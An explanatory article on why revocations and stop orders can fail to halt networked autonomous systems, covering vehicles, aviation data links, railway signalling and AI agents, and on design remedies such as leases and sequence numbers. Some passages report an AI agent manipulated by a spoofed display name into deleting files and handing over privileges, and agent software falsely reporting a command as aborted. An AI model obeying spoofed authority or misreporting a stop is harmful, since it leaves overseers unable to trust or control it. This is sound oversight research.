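# How a revoked command can fail to stop a networked autonomous system, and the designs that guard against it

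## What has to happen between a stop order and a stop?

Many machines and programs take orders over a network and carry them out with little supervision. Examples include delivery vehicles, drones, spacecraft, industrial robots and AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and other software executes them. The people in charge of such a system sometimes change their minds or notice a danger, and withdraw an order or permission they gave earlier. This withdrawal, called a revocation, is a message like any other, so it takes time to travel and can get lost. The system continues under the old order until some component at the receiving end acts on the revocation.

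The delay matters because the commanding party cannot reverse some changes in the world alone, such as a payment that has left the account or a brake that has released. In this field, such a change is called an effect. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt running technology, Perez (2026) argues that the familiar red button is misleading because it treats stopping as a single decisive act. Stopping a networked system is closer to a sequence: someone issues the order, a transmitter sends it, the machine receives it, software checks it, and a component enforces it. The order prevents the effect only if these steps are completed in time.

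### From the operator's hand to the brake

Suppose an operator in a distant control room can order a small delivery vehicle on a city street to stop. The vehicle can fail to stop because nobody gives the order. A similar failure occurred on an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, Perez recounts, and he died ten days later.

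After the operator presses the button, the order may sit in a queue in the control room, get lost in a radio shadow, or arrive seconds late. It may also arrive altered, even if each link checks for errors. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a group of networks at MIT that checked every packet on each hop between gateways. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its own buffers, where there was no check. The programmers had assumed that the network was handling errors, and over time the swaps damaged the source files of an operating system. A stop order therefore needs a check that covers the whole path from the control room to the component that acts on it, even if every link has its own checks.

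That component still has to verify that the order is intact, recent, meant for this vehicle, and from somebody entitled to give it. Forgery is the obvious failure, and a forged stop can do as much harm as a forged "proceed". Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. But every check takes time, and a vehicle with a wrong clock or an expired key may reject a genuine stop.

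An accepted order has to reach the enforcement point, the component that can actually refuse an action. In the vehicle this is the brake controller. For an AI agent it is often a tool gateway, a program that stands between the agent and the services it uses. The order can fail at this step if the vehicle's main computer accepts it but a faulty brake controller never applies it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents a six-stage test for software gateways and reports that gateways still honoured a withdrawn permission after the relay in front of them had confirmed receipt.

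A stop can come too late even when it is enforced perfectly. Perez gives the hypothetical case of a financial agent that sells a client's holdings faster than the client can read the confirmations. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of stop controls in agent software, therefore applies its criterion at the end of the sequence, requiring that no further effect of the stopped run occur once the person who asked for the stop has seen it take hold.

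### What a reply proves

The operator in the control room cannot see the brake controller and has to rely on replies. An acknowledgement confirms only that a message arrived. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned one for every message it delivered, but Saltzer and his colleagues report that application programs never got much use out of them. A program needs to know whether the machine at the other end acted, and a failure after delivery can prevent that action. The program therefore needs a reply that only the target application can send, stating whether it carried out the command.

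A missing reply is also ambiguous. Saltzer and colleagues point out that an apparent crash at the far end may be only a lost or badly delayed acknowledgement. The vehicle may have stopped a minute ago, or it may never have received the order. Repeating the order helps, but if the link can lose any message, no number of exchanges can make both ends certain.

Some replies are wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested the software that runs an AI agent and executes its commands. In each of three trials, the testers pressed the interrupt keys during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its intended effect. Three trials of one program are a small sample, but they show that a report of a stop can come from a component that has no information about whether the work has ended.

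### How far the vehicle travels

Suppose the delivery vehicle moves at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it covers after the operator presses the button is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes engage, and a the deceleration. If the order takes 0.25 s to arrive and pass its checks, the vehicle covers 2.5 m in that time. Braking then takes two seconds and another 10 m, for a total of 12.5 m.

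If the link drops at the moment the operator presses the button and returns three seconds later, a vehicle holding its speed travels another 30 m, which brings the total to 42.5 m. Suppose there is a pedestrian crossing 20 m ahead. Without the outage, the vehicle stops 7.5 m short of it. In the outage case, it drives over the crossing at full speed, 1.25 s before the brakes engage. The stop fails because the order arrives too late, even though it arrives intact and the vehicle carries it out correctly.

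A network designer can reduce the 2.5 m with faster links and quicker checks, and can make the 30 m less likely with a second, independent radio link, but cannot shorten the 10 m of braking. Perez makes the same point about trains: no rule can shorten the time a train physically needs to stop, so regulators control the conditions instead, through speed limits, spacing between trains and braking standards. Even with no network delay, the vehicle would travel 10 m before stopping. Slowing it to 8 m/s and keeping the 0.25 s delay reduces the total to 8.4 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

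The vehicle's designer can limit how far it travels during an outage. A controller that starts to brake after one second without a message brings the vehicle to rest 20 m from where the link dropped, however long the silence lasts. Under this arrangement, known as a lease, permission to drive lapses unless someone keeps renewing it. The drawback is that the vehicle also stops for harmless dropouts. For the most urgent stops, the designer can instead remove the network from the sequence altogether. The EU's new machinery rules take this approach. According to a summary by CEN, a European standards body, they require the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders the actions.

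None of these figures includes the operator. One second of hesitation at 10 m/s costs as much as the entire braking distance.

### Cancelling, revoking, stopping and undoing

People use "stop" for several operations that leave the system in quite different states, and problems often arise when someone performs one but expects the effect of another.

Cancellation is a request to abandon work already under way, and the worker may be unable to comply. In A2A, a protocol through which AI agents pass tasks to each other, the receiving agent attempts a cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed", as *Airlock* (2026) notes in a comparison of agent software. *Airlock* also reports that in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, cancelling a run interrupts only the tools that periodically hand back control and leaves the others running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running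 AI Agents*, consider cooperative cancellation necessary for remote work because that work may already be irreversible when the request arrives. A protocol for remote work therefore cannot guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

After an operator revokes a permission, the enforcement point refuses the next action that needs it, but whatever the system has already done stands. If the operator revokes the delivery vehicle's permission to enter a pedestrian zone while the vehicle is inside it, the revocation alone does not bring the vehicle out. Software adds a further difficulty because permissions multiply. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that has received a successful reply to its cancellation, revoked the initial access token (the digital key the agent was using) and watched the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker can still act on a message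 from the agent that a queue elsewhere had already accepted.

An emergency stop is cruder and quicker. The ISO (2006) edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action initiate the stop, and the 2015 edition, which Perez quotes, requires the stop to override all other functions. In what the standards call stop category 0, the device cuts the power at once, which Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, describes as uncontrolled stopping. In category 1, the machine slows down under control before losing power. The choice matters for the delivery vehicle because cutting power to the motor leaves it rolling unless the brakes engage by themselves. An emergency stop also doesn't cancel standing orders. Perez observes that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each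 of them.

Undoing an effect takes new work and new orders, such as issuing a refund, restoring a backup or going back to collect the parcel. Often other people have to agree to it, and sometimes it is impossible. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply a country's drinking water. The agent can be halted in a moment, but the plants take days to return to capacity.

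### Where a system goes when something fails

A stop has to put the system into a safe state, which is the condition its designers have chosen for it to enter when something goes wrong. Standing still is only one option. It suits the delivery vehicle in most places but would be a terrible choice on a level crossing. A chemical plant controls its heat, pressure and reactive material by running, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators were trying to avoid, so they have to shut it down in a set order. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 allows for this by exempting machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, according to the scope printed in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015). The EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but Perez objects that it does not specify what counts as one.

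In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to the safe state. Process plants commonly achieve this by making the dangerous condition depend on a continuous supply of power. For example, electricity holds a fuel valve open against a spring. If the power or the control signal disappears, the spring closes the valve, even if no message arrives.

Fail-closed and fail-open describe only what an enforcement point does when it cannot check whether a permission is still valid. A fail-closed component refuses the action, and a fail-open one allows it. Failing closed is not always safe. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes *fail safe*, which ends a system's functions in a way that prevents damage but might permit a security compromise, from *fail secure*, which keeps the system secure but might permit damage. An electric door lock that opens when the power fails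 lets burglars in, but one that stays locked can trap people in a burning building. Requiring a fresh permission before the delivery vehicle moves guards against a revocation it never received, but may leave it parked in front of an ambulance.

### Why engineers treat accident and attack together

The component that has to respond to a communication problem usually has neither the means nor the time to tell whether it is accidental or deliberate. A vehicle may lose its signal because it is in a tunnel or because someone is jamming it. An order sent a minute ago may have been stuck in a buffer, or someone may have recorded it and sent it again (a replay). Flipped bits can come from electrical noise or from tampering.

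The European railway standard for safety messages, EN 50159, therefore lists both kinds of cause together. Railway News' *European Rail Safety* names them as corruption, repetition, deletion, insertion, re-sequencing, delay and masquerade, which is a false message made to look authentic. Repetition is one of the more dangerous for a stop order, because an old "proceed" that arrives after the stop can set the vehicle moving again.

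Some defences work whatever the cause of the error. The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial automation, matches each type of error with the measures that detect it. A running number on each message exposes repeated and misordered ones, and a time limit exposes unacceptable delay. There are few other defences against a missing order, since cryptography cannot restore a message that a jammer has blocked. The machine has to behave acceptably when no messages arrive, whether they were lost by accident or jammed.

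A plain checksum detects noise very well, but an attacker who alters or invents an order can compute a valid checksum for it. Detecting these messages requires a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key, which shows that someone holding the key produced the message and that it is unaltered. According to a summary in Law Insider's *Security approaches Sample Clauses*, EN 50159 requires cryptographic defences only on open networks where attack is possible, and not on closed networks under the designer's control or open networks where the risk of attack is negligible. The standard's revision relies more on security specialists. Genorma's *prEN 50159* (2024) describes a draft that defines an interface to cybersecurity requirements wherever the risk of unauthorised access is unacceptable, and iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026) describes the new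 edition in similar terms.

An engineer can measure how often a radio link drops by accident along a delivery route and calculate how rarely a three-second outage will coincide with a stop order. That calculation doesn't apply to deliberate jamming, because an attacker can switch on a jammer as the vehicle approaches the crossing.

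## Can the sender know that a revocation arrived?

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle wants to send a repair crew onto the road ahead of it. The operator orders the vehicle to stop and needs to know that it has stopped before the crew steps out. A reply from the vehicle would confirm this, but the link may lose the order or the reply, and repeating the order doesn't guarantee an answer. Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s what two parties can and cannot achieve over such a link.

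### Two generals and a messenger

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters. Jim Gray retold it in 1978 with two generals, and it became known as the Two Generals problem. In Halpern and Moses's version, from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills overlooking a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

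General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. A will not move without that confirmation, and B cannot tell whether A has it. If A confirms the confirmation, A cannot tell whether B received that message.

A short proof shows that no cleverer scheme helps. Suppose that some schemes work, and pick one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Because the scheme guarantees a joint attack, the other general must then attack without having received it. The generals could therefore drop the last message and still have a working scheme, which contradicts the assumption that no working scheme needs fewer messages. A scheme with no messages has no last message to drop, but it cannot work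 because B would never hear of the plan.

In the story the messenger gets through every time, and the generals still cannot attack. The mere possibility of loss is enough.

### Why one more confirmation never suffices

Halpern and Moses explain the result through what each side knows about the other. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows the fact φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. The group has common knowledge of φ if every one of these statements is true:

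Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first message, B knows of the plan; after B's confirmation, A knows that B knows; and after A's reply, B knows that A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, which requires infinitely many levels, so no finite exchange of messages is enough.

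The result applies to more than battle plans. *Common knowledge revisited* states that if communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. The version that matters most for a stop order is in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, which states that it can never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered.

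### What remains possible

The repair crew doesn't need common knowledge. The operator only has to know that the vehicle has stopped, and one reply is enough for that. The vehicle doesn't need to know whether the reply arrived, as long as it stays stopped until it receives a new order. If the link loses the order or the reply, the crew waits safely at the roadside.

The impossibility matters when both half-finished outcomes are harmful. Suppose one operator hands a vehicle over to another. If the second takes control before the first gives it up, the vehicle gets contradictory orders. If the first gives up control before the second takes it, nobody is watching the road. Giving up control and taking it correspond to the two attacks in the story, so no exchange of messages over a lossy link can guarantee that both happen or neither does. The designer has to choose which half-finished outcome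 to allow and make it harmless, for example by having the vehicle stand still whenever nobody is in control.

Air traffic control uses the same idea. Controllers send some instructions to aircraft as text through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). One common instruction is a clearance, which permits the crew to fly a certain route or change altitude. If a controller is unsure whether a clearance reached the aircraft, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires the controller to keep protecting the airspace associated with that clearance until the crew gives an appropriate response. This keeps other aircraft clear whether or not the message arrived, but it also means they can't use that airspace in the meantime.

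Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of group knowledge, which correspond to actions that both sides take eventually or within a fixed time of each other. Many real systems can reach these weaker kinds, which are most useful when messages may be late but are sure to arrive. They don't help generals whose messenger may never get through, because the proof above also applies to generals who are willing to attack an hour apart.

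The generals can also achieve a high probability of success. General A could send a hundred messengers and attack regardless, and B could attack if any of them arrives. The plan fails only if the enemy catches all hundred, which may be very unlikely, but A would be attacking without the certainty required in the story.

### Silence and delay look the same

In the framework of Halpern and Moses, a machine knows a fact only if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the machine has observed. By the same test, an operator waiting for a reply doesn't know whether the vehicle has stopped, because a lost order, a late reply and a crashed vehicle computer all look the same from the control room.

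Engineers usually handle a missing reply by setting a timeout, a waiting time after which the software treats the other side as unreachable. If the network guarantees that every reply arrives within two seconds, three seconds of silence show that something has failed, though not what. Many networks give no such guarantee, so engineers have to guess how long to wait. If the timeout is too short, the software treats vehicles that are merely slow to answer as unreachable. A long timeout keeps the operator waiting while a vehicle that never received the revocation continues to drive.

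### What retries buy

If a link loses each message with probability p, independently of the others, it loses all n copies of an order with probability pⁿ. With 10% loss, a single send fails once in ten tries, two sends both fail once in 100, and five all fail once in 100,000. Retries take time, though. If the copies leave 0.2 s apart, the fifth goes out 0.8 s after the first, and a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers another 8 m in that time, although only one order in 10,000 needs the fifth copy.

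The reply also has to cross the link. An order and its reply both get through 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the sender gets no reply to any of the five attempts with probability 0.19⁵, or about 25 times in 100,000. The order fails to reach the vehicle in only one of those 25 cases, so an operator who has heard nothing after five attempts can be about 96% sure that the vehicle received it.

The result is very different if losses are clustered. Suppose that for one order in 1,000, the link is down for longer than all five attempts take. The order now fails about 101 times in 100,000 instead of once, and the operator gets no reply about 125 times. In roughly four out of five of those cases, the vehicle never received the order. Sending ten copies instead of five barely helps, because the outages alone still cause 100 failures. Such a calculation isn't possible if someone is deliberately jamming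 the link.

Message delays can cluster. *Latency Monitor Reject Analysis* (2020), from New Zealand's air traffic control provider, Airways New Zealand, covers 116,377 data link messages to Airbus aircraft between January 2019 and June 2020. The aircraft rejected 101 of them, or about one in 1,152, as more than five minutes old. Six of these rejections came from one aircraft with communication problems, within 43 minutes on 26 October 2019. That would almost never happen if delays occurred independently at the average rate.

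Retrying for longer can outlast an outage, but the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. A second route that fails for different reasons is usually better. Air traffic controllers, for example, also have voice radio. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* requires them to establish voice contact if an aircraft's data link connection drops unexpectedly and they are not already in contact by voice.

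### Orders that arrive twice

A control room that repeats an order until it gets a reply provides at-least-once delivery. The order arrives if the link recovers, but it may arrive several times, because the control room also retries when only the reply was lost. If the control room sends each order only once, or the vehicle discards repeats, delivery is at-most-once. The vehicle then never acts on an order twice, but if an order is sent only once and lost, the vehicle never acts on it.

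At-least-once delivery is normally the better choice for a stop order, provided that repeats do no harm. "Set speed to zero" has the same result however often it arrives, but each repeat of "Reduce speed by 2 m/s" lowers the speed again. A button that toggles between stop and go is dangerous because a second copy of the command undoes the first. Engineers call a command idempotent if carrying it out twice leaves the same state as carrying it out once.

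Some commands, such as a payment, can't easily take this form. The sender can instead attach a unique identifier to the command and reuse it on every retry. The receiver records the identifiers of commands it has carried out, and answers a repeat with the earlier result instead of acting again. The command can then be delivered repeatedly but take effect only once, as long as the record survives a restart. If the receiver crashes after paying but before recording the payment, it may pay twice, unless it can do both in a single step or the bank also recognises the identifier.

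Filters for duplicates can also discard new messages. The Central Reporting Agency's *FANS Problem Report Briefing* (2018), which reviews faults in aircraft data links, describes such a problem on the Boeing 777. Because of an oversight in the communication protocol, the aircraft sometimes misidentified a new message as a copy of an earlier one, acknowledged it, and then discarded it. A revocation lost this way would be particularly hard to notice, because the sender would have received an acknowledgement.

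Replies also need identifiers, because without them a controller could take an answer to somebody else's instruction for an answer to his own. The Central Reporting Agency also reports that a Boeing 767 sent 73 "will comply" messages after a control centre ended its connection while the crew still had a message open. In a related case, another 767 sent the crew's reply to the next control centre instead of the one that had sent the message, and the reply carried a reference number that the receiving centre did not recognise.

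### An old "go" after a new "stop"

Making repeated orders harmless is not enough if different orders can arrive out of sequence. Suppose the operator sends "go" and the message gets stuck in a buffer. A pedestrian appears, and the operator sends "stop", which travels by another route and arrives first. The vehicle halts. The delayed "go" then arrives, undamaged and from the right sender, and the vehicle drives off. Retries make this more likely, since several copies of the "go" may still be in transit when the operator sends the "stop".

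Sequence numbers prevent a delayed "go" from overriding a later "stop". The control room numbers its orders, say 41 for the "go" and 42 for the "stop". The vehicle stores the highest number it has accepted and ignores any order whose number is not higher. After accepting 42, it discards 41 even if 41 arrives later. A retry has to keep its original number, because a "go" resent as 43 would override the "stop".

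The vehicle must not wait for missing orders either, and should obey the newest one at once. File-transfer software usually holds back later pieces until the earlier ones have arrived, because a file with a gap is useless. If the vehicle handled orders the same way, losing order 41 would delay a "stop" sent as order 42.

The counter can also fail. If the vehicle loses the count during a restart, an old "go" command looks new again. At ten messages a second, a counter with 256 values starts over after 25.6 s, and from then on an old message can pass for a recent one. Two control rooms with separate counters cannot put their commands in sequence unless they agree on a common numbering.

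Even a perfect counter shows only the sequence of messages, not their age. If the "stop" (number 42) is lost and the "go" (number 41) arrives an hour late, the vehicle accepts the "go" because it never received the higher number. To refuse it, the vehicle needs a time limit on the command itself. A time limit also offers a way around the Two Generals problem, because a command that expires needs no further message to end it.

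### Clearances that reached the wrong flight

In 2017, clearances without an effective time limit reached aircraft that were already on another flight. The messages had been waiting in the Iridium satellite network, which kept trying to deliver a message for up to 24 hours, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2017).

In the more serious case, an aircraft's satellite equipment locked up. The Central Reporting Agency found from the crew's report and the message log that 11 messages, some up to six hours old, arrived in quick succession when the crew switched the equipment off and on again. One was a climb clearance for the aircraft's previous flight. The crew obeyed it and climbed, by 1,000 feet according to OPSGROUP's *Iridium fault fixed*. They soon realised the mistake and radioed the controllers in Oakland. Code7700's *Latency Timer*, a page on a reference site for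 pilots, dates the event to 12 September.

The other case involved no apparent fault in the aircraft. Iridium received three messages shortly before the aircraft switched to another satellite network, Inmarsat. It kept them and delivered them nearly 24 hours later, when the aircraft switched back. One was again a climb clearance for an earlier flight, but this crew suspected that it was old and did not follow it. The NBAA notice from October 2017 seems to merge the two events, because it describes a crew that obeyed a clearance from nearly 24 hours earlier.

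The clearances were useless once the flights ended, but the network kept trying to deliver them. A revocation sent by the same route could have ended up in the same queue. Several control centres, including Auckland, Oakland and New York, temporarily barred aircraft from using Iridium for CPDLC. They lifted the bans after tests showed that the network no longer held messages for long. The Central Reporting Agency gives the new limit as five minutes.

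Sources disagree on whether pilots could see how old a message was. NBAA wrote that CPDLC messages carry time stamps visible to the crew. *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, stated that crews had no access to the time of transmission. IFALPA advised crews to query any altitude change they had not requested.

The Central Reporting Agency classed both events as a known hazard with "a defined but unused mitigation", the message latency monitor. The monitor compares a message's time stamp with the aircraft's clock and flags the message if it is too old. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, describes the procedure in its North Atlantic bulletin *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018). The controllers' system sends the crew a message to set the maximum delay, and the crew enters the value. Airbus aircraft then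 reject a late message without showing it and report the rejection to the controllers. Boeing aircraft display the message with a warning, and the pilot must not act on it before checking with the controller by voice.

The setting is sent over the data link, so it can get lost too. An aircraft that doesn't receive it uses its default. Japan's *Domestic CPDLC Expansion and MLM Implementation* (2026) reports that most Boeing aircraft turn the check off when they open a new connection, with exceptions for transferred connections and some aircraft types. Some Airbus aircraft start with a limit of 600 seconds and others with none. Under the ICAO bulletin, controllers send the setting each time an aircraft enters a new control area. Repeating it is harmless, because a limit set to 300 seconds twice is still 300 seconds.

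The 300-second limit is a compromise. A safety standard pointed to 210 seconds for the most closely spaced oceanic traffic. Airways New Zealand's *FANS1/A CPDLC Latency Timer Value* (2021) reports that North Atlantic planners feared such a short limit would interfere with the ground systems' automatic retries, so they chose 300 seconds as the lowest value expected to avoid this. At that setting, the monitor catches a clearance from an earlier flight but not one that is four minutes late. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 75 km in 300 seconds. Japan has used 300 seconds over the ocean since November 2023 and plans to start with 180 seconds in domestic airspace, where controllers issue instructions more often.

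The monitor has worked in New Zealand, though with gaps. Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* (2022) reports no significant problems in four years, but crews on about 5% of the traffic replied that they could not set the limit. The check also depends on the aircraft's clock. Ten of the 101 rejections in the earlier count came from clock errors on board, and a software bug later made aircraft reject two messages that were only 14 and 16 seconds old because the hour had changed while they were in transit.

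An age limit also suits permissions better than revocations. A ten-minute-old climb clearance may be dangerous, but a ten-minute-old order to stop climbing may still be the controller's latest decision. The Airbus software hides both kinds of late message and asks the controller to resend the message or call, which works because someone is there to answer. A vehicle with nobody on board should usually refuse a late "go" but obey a late "stop", unless it has already accepted a newer order.

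## How can permission end without a message?

If the delivery vehicle may drive only under a lease, a permission that expires unless renewed, the operator can stop it by not renewing the lease. The lease expires even if the link fails, so a lost revocation can delay the stop only until then.

The computing term comes from Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989). The regular message that renews the vehicle's lease is a heartbeat.

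### Handles, pedals and watchdogs

The idea is older than computer networks. Many trains have a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed, and the brakes engage if the driver collapses and lets go. This dead man's switch is a lease with a term close to zero. A watchdog timer does the same job for a computer. It is a hardware countdown that the software must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware restarts the processor or cuts the power to a motor.

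These devices fail if the renewals continue when there is no longer a reason for them. In January 2003 a train driver had a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had held the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve and seven people died.

Software can have the same fault. If a routine that runs on its own timer resets the watchdog, the counter never reaches zero, even when the main program has hung. The delivery vehicle's heartbeats should therefore come from the software that the operator's stop button controls. If a separate network program sends them, they continue after the operator has pressed the button.

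### Waiting instead of asking

Gray and Cheriton designed leases for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. When somebody changed a file, the server had to end every workstation's permission to use its old copy, even if it could not reach the workstation. Some systems avoided the problem by having the workstation check with the server each time it opened a file, which was safe but slow. The later version of the Andrew file system let workstations use their copies until the server notified them of a change. If the notification failed, a workstation could keep using an outdated copy, though a check every ten minutes limited how long.

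With a ten-second lease, the workstation can use its copy for ten seconds without checking with the server. Anyone who wants to change the file must wait until every leaseholder has approved it or its lease has expired, so an unreachable workstation delays the change by ten seconds at most. Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what constant checking required. The server's total load was within 5% of the load with permissions that never expired. Their measurements came from a single workstation recompiling one program, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

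The operator who wants to send a repair crew onto the road can use the same method. Instead of waiting for a reply that may never come, the operator stops the heartbeats and waits until the vehicle must have come to rest. The longest possible wait is

T = L + ε + S

where L is the length of the lease, ε the largest possible clock error, and S the time the vehicle needs to stop. With a 2 s lease, a clock error of 0.1 s and two seconds of braking, the crew can step out after 4.1 s. The operator needs no message from the vehicle, though the brake controller must work and must enforce the lease.

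The formula assumes that the lease runs from the moment the control room sends the heartbeat. If the vehicle starts its timer when the heartbeat arrives, one that spent five seconds in a buffer extends the permission by five seconds. Gray and Cheriton therefore subtract the delivery time and the clock allowance from the holder's term:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, t_c is the part the holder can use, m_prop is the travel time of the message, and m_proc is the processing time at each end. If delivery and processing take 0.2 s, the vehicle can use 1.7 s of a 2 s lease. The vehicle has already subtracted the clock error, so the operator doesn't have to add it to the wait.

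If the control room's clock runs fast or the vehicle's runs slow, the operator may send the crew out while the vehicle still holds a valid lease. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary stops. The two clocks don't have to show the same time if they run at nearly the same rate and the control room sends the lease as a duration. The vehicle can then request each renewal and count from the time of its request, which is always earlier than the grant.

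A server that crashes may lose its record of which leases it has granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server saves the longest term it has granted and waits that long after a restart before it allows any changes. A control room that restarts should likewise assume that every vehicle may still be driving until the longest lease has expired.

### Two seconds or three?

A short lease stops the vehicle sooner after a real revocation but causes more false stops. Suppose the control room sends a heartbeat every 0.5 s, and the link loses 5% of them independently. A 2 s lease expires only if four heartbeats in a row go missing. With 7,200 heartbeats an hour, the expected number of false stops is about

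7,200 × 0.05⁴ = 0.045 per hour

or one in 22 hours of driving. A 3 s lease requires six losses in a row, which happens about once in a year of continuous driving. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels up to 10 m further before the brakes engage.

| Lease | Losses in a row that end it | False stops per hour | Travel before braking | Travel including braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 18 | 10 m | 20 m |
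| 2 s | 4 | 0.045 | 20 m | 30 m |
| 3 s | 6 | 0.0001 | 30 m | 40 m |

None of these leases stops the vehicle comfortably short of a pedestrian crossing 20 m ahead. The 1 s lease stops it just at the crossing, but causes a false stop every few minutes in each vehicle. Across a fleet of 1,000 vehicles on the road, a 2 s lease produces 45 false stops an hour and a 3 s lease about one every nine hours.

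The fourth heartbeat leaves exactly 2 s after the last one that got through and takes some time to arrive. Unless the designer adds a small margin to the lease, three losses are enough to end it, and the rate rises twentyfold to 0.9 an hour.

Clustered losses change this result, as they do for retries. If the vehicle passes through a radio shadow lasting more than three seconds once every 100 hours, the shadow alone causes 0.01 false stops an hour, about 90 times the figure in the table. A designer should therefore measure how long real outages last along the route before choosing the lease length.

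### A holder that wakes up too late

A lease also fails if its holder doesn't detect that it has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that obtains a lease to update a shared file and then freezes, for example because its runtime pauses it to reclaim memory. Such pauses have occasionally lasted minutes. The lease expires, and a second program obtains a new one and changes the file. The first program then resumes where it left off and overwrites the change.

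A program can check its lease just before writing and still write after the lease expires, because it can freeze between the check and the write. Even if the program never freezes, the network can delay its request until after the lease expires. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub, a site that hosts software code, in which the network held packets for about 90 seconds.

His remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a lease. In his example, the first program receives token 33 and the second receives 34. Each program attaches its token to every write. After the storage server has handled a write with token 34, it rejects any write with token 33, even if the first program hasn't noticed that its lease has expired.

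The same method would give two control rooms the common numbering they need. A service that lets one room command at a time can issue a higher number each time it grants permission. If the first room's computer freezes and the second room takes over, the vehicle rejects any command the first computer sends with its old number after it recovers. Hazelcast, a company that makes data-storage software, documents a lock that works this way. A client that fails to send its regular heartbeat signals loses the lock, and the external service it writes to rejects its later write.

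Fencing doesn't block every old order. The vehicle can refuse token 33 only after it has seen 34, so it will still accept an old order that arrives before the new control room's first message. If the operator revokes a permission without giving it to anyone else, there may be no higher token. The vehicle therefore needs to check for itself whether the lease has expired, using a timer that keeps running if its main computer freezes.

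Kleppmann was criticizing Redlock, a locking scheme for the Redis database that runs on several servers, typically five. A client holds the lock if a majority of the servers grant it. He showed that if one server's clock jumps forward, the lock can expire early there, and a second client can then get a majority too. Redlock also lacked fencing tokens, numbers that rise with each new lock and let the protected resource refuse the first client. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, defended the scheme as safe in practice. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, both men agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them.

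### Movement authorities on European railways

Railways in Europe have built the end of permission into their signalling. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may move only within a movement authority. The authority's far limit is called the end of authority, which the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF, 2019) defines as the location to which the train may move and where the target speed is zero. On lines with ETCS level 2, a computer called the radio block centre sends movement authorities to trains by radio. The train's own computer calculates when the train must brake for the end of authority and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

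A movement authority is thus a lease limited by distance, so a train that receives no further messages stops at the end of the track it has already been given. SUBSET-026, the ETCS requirements specification, also provides for time limits. The radio block centre can divide an authority into sections and attach a timer to each one. If the timer runs out before the train passes a set location, the train's computer shortens the authority to end at the start of that section. The signalling system can wait until the same timer has run out before it gives the track to another train.

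When a danger appears, waiting may take too long. SUBSET-026 then provides several messages that act sooner:

- A request to shorten the authority proposes a nearer end point. The train's computer accepts it only if the train can still brake for that point in the normal way. Otherwise it keeps the old authority and reports the refusal.
- A conditional emergency stop names a location. If the front of the train has already passed it, the train's computer rejects the order. Otherwise the location becomes the new end of authority, even if the train is now too close to stop in time.
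- An unconditional emergency stop applies the emergency brake at once, wherever the train is.

The condition is useful when a tree has fallen across the line, because a train approaching the tree has to stop but one that has already passed it can continue. The train's reply to an emergency stop shows whether its computer accepted the order, not just whether the message arrived. An accepted stop remains in force until the radio block centre revokes it by its number. Until then, the train rejects new movement authorities, so a delayed "go" cannot override the stop.

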